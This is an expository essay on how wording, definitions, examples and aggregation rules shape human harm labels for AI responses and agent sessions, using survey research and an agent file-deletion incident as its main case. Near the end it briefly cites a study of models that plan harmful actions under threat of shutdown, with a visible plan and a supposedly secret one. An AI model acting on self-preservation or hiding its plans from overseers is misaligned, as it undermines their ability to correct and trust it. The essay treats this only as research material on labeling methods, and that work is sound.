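# How task framing and instructions change human judgments of whether AI actions are harmful

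## What harm labels are for and how people arrive at an answer

A harm label is a recorded judgment that a case is harmful or safe. A case may be a user's request to an AI system, a model's response, or the record of what an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools) did on a computer. Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, make these judgments. The instrument is everything that elicits the judgment, from the instructions to the order of the buttons. The harm rate is the share of cases that raters label harmful.

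Survey researchers have known for decades that answers change with the wording, response options and order of questions. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) compares labeling to a web survey, because labelers see a stimulus and choose from a fixed set of options. A harm rate therefore depends on both the AI system's conduct and the design of the labeling task. Few randomized experiments have varied that design for judgments of AI agents' actions, so most of the evidence comes from related work, such as opinion surveys, hate-speech labeling and moral psychology.

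### One case from screen to dataset

Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* (September 2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a mistake with junctions, folder entries that point to a folder elsewhere on the disk. A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), adds that the agent made the error while setting up a test environment, then stopped and admitted it.

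If a developer asked a rater to label the record of this session, the rater would see something like the materials used in *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Its four raters received a description of the task, a rubric for success, a list of unsafe actions and consequences specific to that task, and all of the agent's screenshots and actions in order. They had to choose "Unsafe" if the agent did anything on the list at any point, whether or not it finished the task. Whoever writes the list therefore makes much of the judgment before the rater sees the session. If the list for the deletion case included "removes files outside the test folder", the label would be "Unsafe" regardless of the apology, but the same rule could produce "Safe" if whoever wrote the list had not thought of junctions.

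The answer also depends on which labels raters can choose from. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan long computer tasks, raters chose among safe, unsafe and "execution_failed". A rater could plausibly choose "execution_failed" for the deletion, since a technical mistake caused it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, also gave raters a third label, for incomplete, malformed or wrong-target actions, but told them not to use it when the action carried out unsafe behavior, so under that rule they would label the deletion "unsafe".

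Several raters usually judge each case, and the team must turn their answers into one label. The *RealGUINoise* raters discussed each disagreement until they settled on a label. Other teams take a majority vote or discard the disputed cases. The dataset often contains only a one-word label for each case, so its users may be unable to tell what question the raters were answering. Many papers do not describe their labeling process at all, which *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) attributes to a long habit of undervaluing work on data.

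### Where the labels go

Developers use some labels to train models directly. In training from human feedback, raters compare or score a model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters favored. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes one web interface that all the raters and researchers used. If the design of that interface influenced answers, it could have influenced all of them.

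Other labels are used to train safety filters, which are classifiers that block requests or responses they classify as harmful. The closest experimental evidence on how task design affects such classifiers concerns hate speech. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on labels that raters had given to the same tweets under five versions of the labeling task, and the classifiers' predictions differed with the version.

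Benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases, often report a harm rate as their headline result. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 items and found that the most advanced ones acted unsafely on 27–40% of items where the request could not be fulfilled safely, against 5–7% where it could. At this scale, most of the labeling is done by an automated judge, a language model instructed to label cases as a human rater would, and human labels are used to check it. The two *LPS-Bench* raters disagreed on six of 216 agent records, and the automated judge matched their shared verdict on 202 of the other 210. Agreement was lower in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), where pairs of raters gave the same label to 128 of 160 records (80.0%). Its automated judge matched 78.1% of the individual human labels and 85.2% of the labels on which a pair agreed. The judge therefore looks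 better when disputed records are excluded, but those are probably the records where a change of wording would change the most labels.

Developers can also use labels to review agents' conduct. In *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety in organizations, three experts each read the full record of an episode, marked it safe or unsafe, and wrote down the evidence and their reasons. After settling their disagreements, they stored the result in a memory bank so that later decisions could draw on both safe and unsafe examples.

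### Four steps to an answer

In the standard four-step account, a survey respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and fits that judgment to one of the options. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) set out this account for attitude questions in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, and extended it with Lance Rips in a 2000 book. The survey's design can influence the answer at each step.

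Interpreting a question has several parts. Rosenfeld Media's *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (2011) lists those that the 2000 book distinguishes: attending to the question and instructions, working out the question's logical form, identifying what information it seeks, and linking its key terms to concepts. A rater who reads "Was this action harmful?" has to link "harmful" to a concept, such as the damage done or the agent's disregard for the user. If the question leaves this open, the rater may infer the meaning from the context. Tourangeau and Rasinski demonstrated this with the Monetary Control Bill, an American bill so obscure that most respondents had no view of it. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 27.5% of respondents favored the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions and 8.8% when the inflation questions were scattered through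 the questionnaire. Respondents had apparently taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, the effect vanished once the question explained the issue, which is good evidence that the preceding questions had affected how respondents interpreted it.

Tourangeau and Rasinski describe retrieval as a kind of sampling. People recall only some of their beliefs about a matter, and those that come to mind most easily are overrepresented. In labeling, unlike in a survey, much of the relevant information is on the screen. The rater still has to find the important lines in a long record and recall what the record leaves out, such as whether a user can normally restore deleted files. An instrument that highlights the deletion command or mentions backups changes what the rater has in mind at the next step.

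To form a judgment, people place each consideration on some scale, give it a weight and combine the results, perhaps by averaging. In the deletion case, the considerations might include the number of files, the absence of any evident purpose to destroy them, and the prompt admission. Shang and colleagues identify six features that affect how risky an agent's action is, including whether anyone can review it before it takes effect and whether anyone can reverse it afterwards. They varied these features to test agents, so their results do not show how raters weigh them. But a rating form that mentions reversibility would presumably lead more raters to consider it, and a catastrophic example in the instructions could make the loss of 48,000 files look minor by comparison.

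Raters with extreme views can easily fit their judgment to the options, but a rater who thinks "careless, and fairly bad" has more difficulty when the only options are "safe" and "unsafe". Krosnick and Presser (2009) report in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, their review of questionnaire research, that people whose judgment lies near the division between two scale points are more likely to switch between them from one occasion to the next. Respondents may also edit an answer at this stage to keep it consistent with earlier ones or to make it more socially acceptable.

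The four steps are an idealization. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper that applies survey methods to the labeling of AI training data, note that respondents can return to an earlier step, because reading the options may change how they understand the question. The model also largely leaves out effort. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged the model still productive after thirty years, but in need of supplements that cover motivation and the social side of an interview.

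### When people take shortcuts

The main addition to the four-step model concerning motivation is satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer without the effort a careful one would need. The political psychologist Jon Krosnick brought the idea into survey research in 1991, borrowing the term from Herbert Simon. Krosnick and Presser distinguish a weak form, in which a person goes through all four steps less thoroughly and takes the first answer that seems good enough, from a strong form, in which the person skips retrieval and judgment altogether. In the strong form, the person looks for a cue in the wording that suggests an easily defended answer, and picks arbitrarily if there is none. Satisficing is more likely when the task is harder and when the respondent is less able or less motivated.

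Harm labeling can do badly on the first and last of these. The record of an agent's session may be long and technical. Cases resemble one another, and Eckman and colleagues point out that raters often continue until they choose to stop, whereas a survey has a fixed number of questions. Some of the InstructGPT raters found their task repetitive, although most of the 19 who answered a satisfaction survey enjoyed it. Survey respondents also tend to skip instructions and not open definitions, especially when they believe they already understand the concept. Nearly everyone believes they understand the everyday word "harmful," so few raters may read a careful definition placed behind a link.

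### Opinions, facts and the cases in between

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, distinguish questions of fact, which have a true answer that someone could in principle establish without asking the respondent, from questions of opinion, which do not. They add a type that combines the two by asking for an evaluation of something factual, such as whether one's health is excellent, good, fair or poor. "Was the deletion harmful?" belongs to this type. The rater is evaluating how bad it was that certain files disappeared, and which files disappeared is a matter of record.

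Wording affects answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones because people often don't already have an opinion to recall. They form one on the spot, drawing partly on the question, the answer options and the preceding items. Someone who knows whether the agent touched a particular folder has less use for such hints.

The difference is one of degree, because the way a question is asked can also change answers about facts that people know at least roughly, such as their income. Kalton and Schuman describe telephone surveys that measured family income through a series of yes-or-no questions. One version started at "more than $5,000" and went up until the respondent answered no, and another started at $25,000 and went down until the respondent answered yes. The share of respondents who reported an income of $15,000 or more was 37.5% in the first version and 63.7% in the second.

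Ratings of agents loosely fit this distinction. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), four raters judged each of 100 groups of related test tasks for tool-using agents, scoring helpfulness and the risk of the agent's tool calls from 0 to 3. Pairs of raters gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for risk but only 49.6% for helpfulness, which seems more a matter of taste. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raises the figure for risk only to 91.7%, so when two raters disagreed about risk, their scores almost always differed by at least two points. They seem to have disagreed more about what counts as risk than about how severe it was.

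### Error that averages out and error that does not

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) opens with two problems. The same people give different answers at different times, and seemingly trivial changes in a questionnaire alter the answers people give. The first problem is largely random error. One rater is tired, another misreads a line, and across many raters these errors go in different directions. The second is a systematic shift, which moves the answers to one version of a question in the same direction.

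Suppose that under version A of an instrument each rater has a 60% chance of calling the deletion harmful, and under version B a 45% chance. (The numbers are invented.) With 100 raters the observed share will typically land within about five percentage points of 60 or of 45, and with 10,000 raters within about half a point. The 15 points between the versions stay where they are. If a majority vote decides the final label, extra raters make matters worse:

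| Raters | Chance that the majority says "harmful", version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

With 101 raters each version gives a nearly settled verdict, and the verdicts are opposite.

Random error can also distort a harm rate if each case has few raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are harmful and each rater mislabels 5% of cases at random. With one rater per case, raters will on average label 95 harmful cases and 45 safe ones as harmful, for a harm rate of 14% instead of 10%. Using the majority label from three raters per case lowers the rate to about 10.6%. Adding more cases with one rater each would leave it at 14%.

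Agreement among raters is the usual check on label quality, but it cannot detect a shift that all the raters share. Harvey and colleagues make the general point that raters may agree while misinterpreting a concept or following an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Discussion until consensus has the same limit, since all the participants have read the same instructions. Testing a trained classifier does not help either if the test labels come from the same instrument as the training labels. Beck observes that performance metrics cannot detect an error that occurs in both the training and test data.

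### Isolating the effect of the wording

Researchers have to vary how a question is presented to find out whether the presentation shifts people's answers. In a split-ballot experiment, they randomly assign people to different versions of a question and compare the answers. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in their politics, expertise or patience, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the version of the question.

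Kalton and Schuman give an example from Schuman's work with Stanley Presser, which used two versions of a statement. The first was that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and the second was the reverse. Agreeing with the first should mean disagreeing with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second, a gap of 16.4 points.

A developer could do the same with the deletion case. If 60% of one group of 500 raters and 50% of another called the deletion harmful, with each rater labeling only one case, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If each rater labels many cases, the calculation has to change because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. Kern and colleagues adjusted their tests for this.

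An experiment that compares two versions of a question measures how much the answers differ, but not which version is better. For a factual question, researchers can sometimes check the answers against records. For example, a developer could check the disk to see which version of "Did the agent delete files outside the test folder?" drew more correct answers. Nobody can look up whether the deletion was harmful, so researchers have to choose between two wordings of that question based on what the label is supposed to measure.

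## Asking whether an action is harmful, wrong, or should be allowed

Two wordings that look interchangeable can measure different things. The best-known example is a split-ballot experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Half of the respondents heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half heard the same question with "forbid" instead of "allow". Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, yet *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% said no to "allow" and only 46% said yes to "forbid". Frankovic's CBS News column *Forbid Or Allow?* gives the more familiar figures of 75% and 54%. These exclude people with no opinion, roughly one in six, which widens the gap from 16 points to 21.

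Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found this forbid/allow asymmetry again in the 1970s, but it does not appear every time. Frankovic cites the 1989 General Social Survey in the United States, where 19% of respondents would forbid marriages between black and white people and 32% would not allow them. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 34% and 35%. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) concludes from the replications that the effect varies in size and even in direction. It also describes a meta-analysis by Bregje Holleman that found a large average effect, but so much variation that some new experiments should show the opposite result.

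Klein and colleagues repeated the allow/forbid question in 36 samples and reported a significant effect in 35. However, their effect size is three times Rugg's, which seems too large for the asymmetry alone. Some of it may simply reflect that people who say yes to "allow" tend to say no to "forbid".

### Whether the opinion changes or only the answer

Rugg thought the word "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). If so, the wording changes what people think about, and perhaps their opinion of the ban. Holleman instead proposes that people hold the same opinion under either wording but translate it differently into yes or no.

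*The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) tested this with questions about the environment and about ethnic groups. If people drew on different opinions for the two verbs, answers to a "forbid" question should correlate less with answers to an "allow" question than with answers to another "forbid" question. After correction for measurement error, the correlations were identical. This is good evidence that "forbid" and "allow" questions rank people in the same order, but it does not completely rule out Rugg's explanation, because the order and the correlations would also stay the same if "forbid" made everyone more tolerant by the same amount.

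Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, found that people read "forbid" and "allow" questions equally fast but took longer to choose an answer when the verb was "forbid". In their model, people have a higher threshold for answering yes to "forbid", so they need a stronger objection to say yes.

That experiment showed the question and the answer options separately, so nobody could look back at the question. In *Agree or Disagree?*, Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2011) let people look back. They gave 56 people a survey on Dutch smoking policy, with positive and negative versions of the questions, and tracked the eye movements of 28 of them. The first reading took equally long for both versions, but people went back to the negative questions more often. For one group of yes-or-no questions, they reread 52% of the negative versions and 39% of the positive ones. The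 researchers take this as a sign that people had trouble fitting an opinion to the options. However, more rereading did not always come with different answers. In one group of questions with five-point scales, people reread the negative versions more but answered both versions similarly. In another group, the answers differed without more rereading.

On balance, the evidence suggests that switching between "forbid" and "allow" leaves people's opinions roughly the same but changes how they translate those opinions into answers. A common explanation is that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, so people with moderate views say no to both. Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) reports ten experiments in which this accounted for only part of the asymmetry. The answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings. Frankovic similarly notes that "allow" may suggest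 approval as well as permission.

The same could happen with a question about an AI system. A rater with mild doubts about a request might say no to both "Should the model be allowed to answer this?" and "Should the developer forbid the model to answer this?", which would count against the request under the first wording and in its favor under the second. "Harmful" and "safe" may form a similar pair. In twelve experiments on how people rate texts, Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh tested thirteen pairs of opposite adjectives. For five pairs, people were reliably more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. The difference for "personal" and "impersonal" was 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The experiments didn't test "harmful" and "safe", so they are a reason to expect a gap for that pair but don't show how large it would be.

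Some rewordings probably do change people's opinions. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked whether someone who opposed all religion should be "allowed to speak" or "allowed the freedom to speak". Approval was 65.8% with the first wording and 71.7% with the second. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. They attribute the pattern to how much each country values freedom. If they are right, the word "freedom" reminds people of a value that some of them care about, and those people consider it when they form their judgment.

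### Harm, wrongness, blame and permission

"Harmful", "wrong", "blameworthy" and "impermissible" differ in meaning more than "forbid" and "not allow" do, because each depends on different facts. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) uses the psychologist Bertram Malle's classification, which orders moral judgments from simple to complex. The simplest is that something is good or bad. A norm judgment is about whether a rule permits, requires or forbids an act. A judgment of wrongness combines these two and applies to intentional acts. Blame depends on the most information, including what the agent caused, why it acted and whether it could have prevented the outcome.

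Judging harm fits best with the simplest kind of judgment on Malle's list, because an outcome can be bad for someone regardless of what anyone intended. Judging whether an action "should be blocked" is not on the list. It means deciding what to do about a type of action, so it also depends on the downsides of blocking.

The choice of term matters in experiments that separate intention from outcome. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* summarizes 2008 work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people rely mostly on intention when they judge wrongness but on both intention and outcome when they judge punishment. Answers to the two questions are therefore most likely to differ when someone causes harm by accident, or tries to cause harm and fails.

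Changing only the adjective in a moral question usually makes little difference to people's answers. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had 740 people judge 15 short stories, which included trolley problems, lies and a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. Each person used one adjective for all the stories. On a scale from 1 to 9, with higher numbers for stronger condemnation, the averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The adjective made a clearer difference for victimless acts, such as consensual incest, and for disgusting ones, such as sloppy eating. It made no detectable difference for deceit or for the drunk driver. The averages stayed on the same side of the midpoint, and O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use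 different terms.

This is reassuring for researchers who compare averages, but less so for those who use harm labels, which usually have only two values. Individual ratings in the experiment typically had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy" was 0.36 points. If ratings with that spread formed a bell curve centered on the cut-off between "safe" and "harmful", a 0.36-point shift would move about 6% of them across the cut-off. It would move hardly any for cases that nearly everyone condemns or accepts.

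Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had each person rate actions using several terms and again found only subtle differences between the terms. Their 660 participants judged someone who commits a fairly small wrong to prevent a greater one. They read three versions of a dilemma, in which the act was legal, carried a four-year prison sentence, or had no stated legal status. Participants condemned the act more when it was illegal, whichever term the question used. Legal status affected ratings of "impermissible" most, explaining 3.1% of the variation, against 1.5–1.8% for the other terms. This contrast is tentative, because it did not appear when the researchers grouped the data by dilemma.

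Participants also gave harsher answers when asked whether the person *should* do the act, or whether it was the best action, than when asked whether it was wrong. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that people did not want to look cold and calculating. A simpler reason may be that the questions set different standards, since someone can think that an act is not the best option without thinking that it is wrong.

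### The trolley and footbridge experiments

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports experiments in which people answered several of these questions about the same act by a human or an AI. In the first experiment, 195 undergraduates read about a runaway trolley heading toward five people. Either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one person. Participants learned whether the agent had acted, then rated the morality, permissibility, wrongness and blameworthiness of its behavior on 100-point sliders.

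In the second experiment, 194 other students judged the footbridge dilemma, in which the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone into its path. In the third, 236 students judged both dilemmas. The table shows where ratings of the human and the AI differed significantly. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of agent had no effect.

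| Rating | Trolley only | Footbridge only | Both dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | AI 53.1, human 61.7 (*p* = .033) | None | None |
| Permissibility | None | None | Trolley: AI 50.0, human 58.6 (*p* = .010) |
| Wrongness | None | None | None |
| Blame | AI 44.0, human 31.6 (*p* = .001) | None | None |

Ratings of wrongness never differed between the human and the AI. In the trolley dilemma, participants blamed the AI more than the human in the first experiment and considered its behavior less permissible in the third. In the footbridge dilemma, their judgments depended on what the agent did, regardless of whether it was a human or an AI. They rated the wrongness of pushing the person at 64.7 and of standing by at 39.4.

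These results give only weak support to the idea that judgments of blame and wrongness can diverge for AI agents. No single rating differed by type of agent in both of the experiments that used the trolley dilemma. In the third experiment, the evidence that the type of agent mattered more in one dilemma than in the other was only marginal, for both permissibility (*p* = .088) and blame (*p* = .061). The blame result from the first experiment is the most convincing, since it would remain significant after a correction for testing four ratings. Even for that experiment, the paper does not directly test whether the type of agent affected blame more than wrongness, which can't be inferred from one result being significant and the other not.

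If the blame result holds up, comparisons between AI agents and human workers would depend on what raters are asked. The AI would look worse than a person who did the same thing if raters assigned blame, but about the same if they judged wrongness.

### One deletion, five questions

The coding agent that deleted 48,000 files by mistake is a useful test case because it caused damage without apparent intent. If the user had no backup and had authorized deletions only in a test folder, one thoughtful rater could answer five questions about the session as follows.

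| Question | What the answer depends on | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the deletion harmful? | What the user lost and whether they can restore it | Yes |
| Was it morally wrong? | What the agent was trying to do and how careful it was | No, it was an accident |
| Is the agent to blame? | Whether it could have foreseen the result, and whether software can bear blame at all | No |
| Was it impermissible? | What the user had authorized | Yes |
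| Should a safeguard have blocked it? | What a safeguard could have detected, and how much useful work it would also have stopped | Yes, if it could tell that the files lay outside the test folder |

Another rater could reasonably answer yes to all five, reasoning that an agent that can delete files should check where a folder leads. The first rater's answers are still consistent. The word "morally" matters in the second question because a mistaken command is "wrong" in the sense of incorrect, and a rater asked only "Was it wrong?" might answer in that sense.

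Some combinations of answers are harder to defend. On Malle's account, blame builds on a judgment that something was wrong, so "blameworthy but not wrong" needs an explanation. A rater who calls the deletion impermissible but also says the user's rules allowed it has either made a mistake or understood one of the questions differently.

Suppose that in another session, an agent issues a command to erase files the user told it to keep, but a permission setting blocks the command. A rater could say the action was not harmful because nothing was lost, yet still call it wrong and impermissible and want a safeguard against it.

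The choice of question can therefore change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose that in 100 sessions, agent A causes ten damaging accidents and makes two deliberate attempts that fail, while agent B causes three accidents and makes eight such attempts. By the reasoning above, asking "Was it harmful?" gives a rate of 10% for A and 3% for B, while asking "Was it morally wrong?" gives 2% for A and 8% for B.

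### When a difference is not an error

One objection to calling these differences wording effects is that nobody has made an error. Someone who says the deletion was harmful but not wrong has answered two different questions, and both answers may be right. *Means to an end* gives a similar example of a person who thinks an act is forbidden but opposes punishing it because they believe in prison reform.

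The objection holds when the answers differ because of something only one question asks about, such as the agent's intention or the user's rules. One way to check is to show the same person both questions. The rater in the deletion case could see "harmful" and "morally wrong" side by side, keep both answers and explain why. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's participants used all the terms in one sitting and still answered "should" more harshly than "wrong", so they apparently did not treat the terms as synonyms. It is much harder to defend saying that the government should not allow a speech and should not forbid it. Most people who noticed they had said both would presumably want to change one answer. The objection fails for that pair and for any other questions meant to be exact opposites.

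It is a mistake for a researcher to ask one question and report the answer to another. The *RealGUINoise* raters had to choose "Unsafe" whenever an agent did something on a list of forbidden actions, so their labels show whether an action was allowed. If someone reported the share of "Unsafe" labels as a harm rate, it would include forbidden actions that hurt nobody and leave out damaging actions that were not on the list, even if every rater followed the instructions perfectly. A developer makes the same mistake by comparing this year's "harmful" labels with last year's "should be blocked" labels and treating the difference as a change in the model.

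Finally, the objection assumes that everyone interprets a question the same way. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* criticizes the many experiments that ask whether an act is "appropriate", because the word does not distinguish acts that are merely permissible from acts that are required. "Was the model's refusal appropriate?" has the same problem. Two raters who agree that the model was allowed to refuse, but not required to, may still give opposite answers. Asking separately whether the model was allowed to refuse and whether it was required to would show that they agree.

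## Definitions, examples and rules in the instructions

To get raters to answer the same question, a developer can split a vague question in two or explain it in the instructions. There, the developer can define harm, give worked examples, tell raters whether to use their own standard or a written policy, and explain how to combine several observations into one label.

Raters also need to know which part of a case to judge. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters judged each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. The task was to judge only the model's response, but some raters regularly chose "unsafe" when the user had written something harmful and the model had answered safely. Others differed from the expert labels on points the instructions left open, calling a response unsafe because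 the model changed the subject without objecting or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Better instructions could probably stop raters from mistakenly judging the user instead of the AI. They could also make raters agree about replies that change the subject, but only by deciding for them a question on which they really disagree. Mistakes and differences of opinion can be hard to tell apart. Oesterling and colleagues inferred each rater's rules by fitting a simple model to that person's labels, so a rater who seems to have misread the task may actually believe that a friendly reply to a hateful message is unsafe.

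### Raters' own views or a written standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches to labeling. Descriptive labeling asks raters for their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive labeling requires raters to apply one standard from written guidelines, whatever their own views. Someone studying how people differ about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets commit to neither approach, so their labels neither show a meaningful range of opinion nor apply a single standard consistently.

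In one experiment, 60 crowdworkers in the UK, randomly split into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group received different instructions.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
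| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines, and a request to set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance given how often they use each label. It is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Asking about "criteria" and adding a one-sentence definition (abuse that targets a protected group) did not raise agreement above the level among raters who gave their own opinions. Raters with the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as that group, so they were probably still relying on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal.

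The gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, whereas most datasets contain many cases that nobody disputes. The group with detailed guidelines was also the only one that had to set personal feelings aside, so part of the gain may come from that requirement. The paper compares how well raters agreed but not how many posts each group called hateful, so it does not show how much the guidelines would change a harm rate.

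### What a definition changes

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, had already found that a short definition does little to improve agreement. They collected German tweets about the European refugee crisis and first labeled the tweets themselves, with two of six researchers judging each one. Although they knew the published definitions of hate speech, their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38. Alpha is another chance-corrected measure of agreement, and Krippendorff recommends a value of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

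They then randomly assigned 56 people to one of two versions of an online survey about 20 of the tweets. Twenty-five people read Twitter's rule against "hateful conduct" at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was from 1 to 6.

The definition did not make people agree more. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and it was not consistently higher for those who saw the definition. People who saw the definition called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech, against 40.3% in the other group, but with so few people that gap could easily be chance (*p* = .26). Offensiveness ratings were nearly the same, at 3.49 and 3.42. The two groups also largely agreed on which tweets were the worst, with a correlation of 0.895 across the 20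 tweets between the shares of each group that called a tweet hate speech.

The clear effect was on banning. People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not (*p* = .01). Those who saw it gave different answers about hate speech and banning in only 18 of 500 instances. Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. A simpler possibility is that the two questions were almost the same for these people, because Twitter's text begins "You may not" and they had just read that Twitter prohibits tweets that fit the definition. A developer that displays its policy above every case could have the same problem with a question like "Should a safeguard have blocked this?", because raters may report what the policy says when the developer wants to know what they think of it.

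Definitions can shift answers more when they describe different things under the same name. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans each rated six news articles for four types of bias. For each type, each participant saw a short or long definition of one of three concepts. The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 out of 6 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. For political bias, the largest gap was only 0.19 points. Participants found all the definitions about equally clear, so confusion is unlikely to explain the differences.

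The long definitions made a difference only for linguistic bias, and that difference was only about a quarter of a point. Wessel and colleagues deliberately left edge cases out of these definitions and just explained the same idea at greater length, which may be why they had little effect while the detailed guidelines in Röttger's experiment succeeded. Extra text probably helps most when it includes rules for the cases that raters would otherwise dispute.

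Definitions of harm vary at least as much. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) defined harm for raters as any comment that directly or indirectly undermines people's safety, dignity or ability to take part in a discussion in good faith. This includes persistently changing the subject to obstruct a conversation, which a definition limited to threats and abuse would leave out.

The meaning of a label can also depend on what the instructions leave out. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), raters saw the original request and a model's response, and said whether the response gave the user what they had asked for in a usable form. The instructions did not mention that the model might have received a reworded version of the request. Karne treats "yes" as "harmful", which makes sense because other researchers had already labeled the original requests harmful.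 The label therefore measures whether someone with the original aim would get what they wanted. Raters would have to see the wording that the model received to judge how careless it was, so the label doesn't measure that.

### Examples that people imitate

Worked examples can make an abstract definition easier to apply. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) describes three rounds of guidelines for labeling careless arguments in reviews of scientific papers. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, rose from 0.31 in the first round to 0.38 in the second and 0.52 in the third, which added examples. The raters had more practice by then, which could explain part of the increase, but agreement also rose steadily among people who had not helped to develop the guidelines.

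People may copy the examples too closely. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them collections of questions that crowdworkers had written after reading instructions with examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a dataset shared one short word pattern, and so did about 60% of the items that the crowdworkers wrote. In a set of questions about the duration of events, every example contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the crowdworkers' questions, although people can ask about duration in many other ways. For two datasets, Parmar and colleagues also tested instructions without examples. The pattern was then much rarer, which is good evidence that people were copying.

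Giving more examples did not reliably help. The instructions for one dataset included 18 examples, 72% of which shared a pattern, and at least 85% of what the crowdworkers wrote had the same pattern.

These people were writing questions, so the study doesn't show that raters imitate examples when they label harm, but something similar could easily happen. If every harmful example in the instructions is about deleted files, raters may watch for deletions and miss an agent that sends a password to a stranger. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each person a different random sample from a large pool of examples. In harm labeling, the random assignment would also let the developer check whether seeing deletion examples changes how raters label other cases.

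### From many steps to one label

The record of an agent's session can contain dozens of actions, so the instructions need a rule for judging the record as a whole. One option is an any-step rule, where a single harmful action makes the whole record harmful. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Survive at All Costs* to study how models behave under the threat of a shutdown. Each model described its planned actions twice, once for users to see and once supposedly in secret. Raters had to mark a plan as harmful if it contained any harmful action, and the whole record as harmful if either plan was.

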